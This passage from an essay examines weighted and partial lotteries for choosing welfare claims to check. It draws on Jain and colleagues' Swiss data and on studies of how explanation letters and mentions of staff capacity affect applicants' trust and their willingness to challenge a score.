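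Jain and colleagues also argue from uncertainty. A score is an estimate, so choosing strictly from the top turns small errors into certain refusals. If many employers buy the same screening software, they can all refuse the same people. If three employers each held their own lottery with even odds, an applicant would have a one in eight chance of being refused by all three.

Their simplest lottery draws winners one at a time, and each person's chance in a draw is

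her score ÷ the total score of everyone still in the draw.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that this works very badly when one claim is much stronger than another. In Jain and colleagues' version of his example, one patient has a 99 per cent chance of surviving with the kidney and another has 1 per cent, and it would be very unfair if the second patient won. Jain and colleagues accept the objection and propose a partial lottery. In their main example, half the places go to the people with the highest scores. The rest are assigned by a weighted lottery among the next people in the ranking, with twice as many people in the lottery as places left.

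In the invented office with 60 places, that would mean checking the top 30 claims and drawing 30 more from those ranked 31st to 90th. If the scores in that range are close together, each of those 60 claims has roughly an even chance. The comparison below shows both rules as capacity varies from 40 to 60 places over the 21 weeks.

| Case | Taking the top k | Partial lottery |
|---|---|---|
| B, 5th | Selected in all 21 weeks | Selected in all 21 weeks |
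| A, 46th | Selected in 15 weeks | About an even chance every week |
| 58th | Selected in 3 weeks | About an even chance every week |
| 75th | Never selected | About an even chance in the 11 weeks with at least 50 places, otherwise none |

Capacity now hardly affects A. It affects cases further down, such as the 75th, but by losing a few places they lose an even chance of selection rather than a certain one.

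The letter would also have to change. An accurate one would read: "Irregular income and three recent changes of address put your claim 46th. We always check the highest-ranked half, and we chose the rest by lot from the next 60 claims. Your chance was about one in two." If A's owner asks why the office checked her claim and not the one ranked 47th, the only true answer is that the draw picked hers. The office would also have to record the odds and the random numbers, because otherwise staff could repeat the draw until they liked the result.

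Jain and colleagues measured how much a lottery wastes places, using Swiss records of unemployed people from 2003, with places in a support programme for a quarter of them. The aim was to reach those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When places went strictly to the people with the highest scores, 63.3 per cent of those selected were in that group. The half-and-half lottery lowered that figure by just 0.8 per cent. In a separate simulation with more than two organisations choosing, a lottery that lowered expected results by about 2 per cent reduced the share of people refused by every organisation by over 20 per cent.

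They also tried using the lottery for the people whose scores were least certain. They trained 11 versions of the model on different samples of the data. Anyone all 11 versions ranked high enough got a place, and the others entered a draw weighted by how many versions had chosen them. With one type of model, this allocated about a third of the places by lot and lowered the results by 0.2 per cent. A letter could then read, "eight of the 11 versions of our model put your claim in the top 60". That claim would be marginal in a different way from A's, because the doubt is about the score and not the staffing.

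It is less clear whether the argument covers checks, because nobody has a claim to be audited. One could say that everyone has a claim to be left alone, and that it is stronger for people with lower scores, but Jain and colleagues don't argue this. They also rule out lotteries in criminal justice because each defendant must be judged separately rather than against others. The Dutch health register still uses something very like their partial lottery for its document checks. Its stated aims are practical, to protect patients and to spare most professionals the paperwork.

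A weighted lottery also carries over any fault in the scores. If a model had added points for foreign nationality, foreigners would still have been more likely to be checked under the lottery. But a lottery would let an office find out how a check affects people. Near the cutoff, only chance would determine who was checked, so the office could later compare those people with the ones who weren't. The Dutch study of benefit checks could not make this comparison.

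### Does "we had room" lower trust?

An office might fear that mentioning capacity makes a check look arbitrary. The most relevant experiments concern rejected job applicants. In *Improving Applicants' Reactions to Rejection Letters*, Gilliland and colleagues (2001) ran two studies with imagined rejections and one with real applicants. Some letters described the hired person's qualifications, some defended the selection process, and some described outside conditions that had led to a hiring freeze. The researchers measured how fair people thought the decision was, whether they would recommend the employer, and whether they applied again. They found strong support for describing the hired person's qualifications and the outside conditions.

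That is encouraging for an office that turns people away, but it may not help one that checks them. "We would have hired you, but we had no money" takes the blame off the applicant. A claimant who is told "We checked you because we had the staff" learns that a busier office would have left her alone, and she may well ask why it checked her at all. A hiring freeze also applies to every applicant, while the invented office checked 60 claims and left out 940.

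A vague mention of scarcity isn't much use either. In a thesis on how multinational companies reject applicants, Maija Uoti found that the most common reason in their letters was a generic remark about the large number of applicants, and that most explanations contained little information. Reassurance about the software may be worse. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment with nearly 250 people that led the researchers to advise employers not to claim that their hiring software is unbiased, because applicants won't believe it and may resent it.

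Berman cites two experiments that bear on how much to disclose. René Kizilcec (2016) gave students different amounts of information about how software had adjusted their grades. Students who got lower grades than they expected trusted the system less unless they were given an explanation of the method, and adding the detailed figures removed that benefit. This counts a little against the form that gives score, rank and cutoff. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. The second is close to A's situation. Explaining the decision raised trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection, though the effects differed between the scenarios. A public notice is therefore probably a poor substitute for a letter.

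*What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) notes that there was little earlier research on the kinds of explanation applicants want. There seems to be even less on explanations for people selected for checks. No published experiment appears to have told people that they were selected partly because staff were available and then measured their trust, so there is no figure for how much this explanation raises or lowers it.

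### Does blaming capacity protect a bad score?

The other worry is that a claimant who reads about the 60 places will attribute her selection to staffing and not check the features. If a feature is wrong or the model is unfair, the office will have discouraged her from raising the objection that might have succeeded.

The capacity form does carry this risk, especially if the office puts the sentence about places first or shortens the part about features to make room for it. The form with the cutoff, by contrast, can help A's owner challenge her score. If the record of irregular income is a mistake and she knows how much it added to her score, she can work out whether she would have been below the cutoff without it and, if so, tell the office that its mistake caused the check. People near the cutoff have the most reason to challenge a score, so telling someone that she was near it should make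 a challenge more likely, if she understands what that means.

No experiment seems to have tested this either, and Gilliland and colleagues did not measure whether applicants challenged the decision. Researchers could easily test it by giving people a claim file and a selection letter that cites one feature wrongly. Half of the letters would include the sentence about 60 places, and some of the rest would include the score and cutoff. The researchers would then count how many readers in each group spot the error and ask for a correction.
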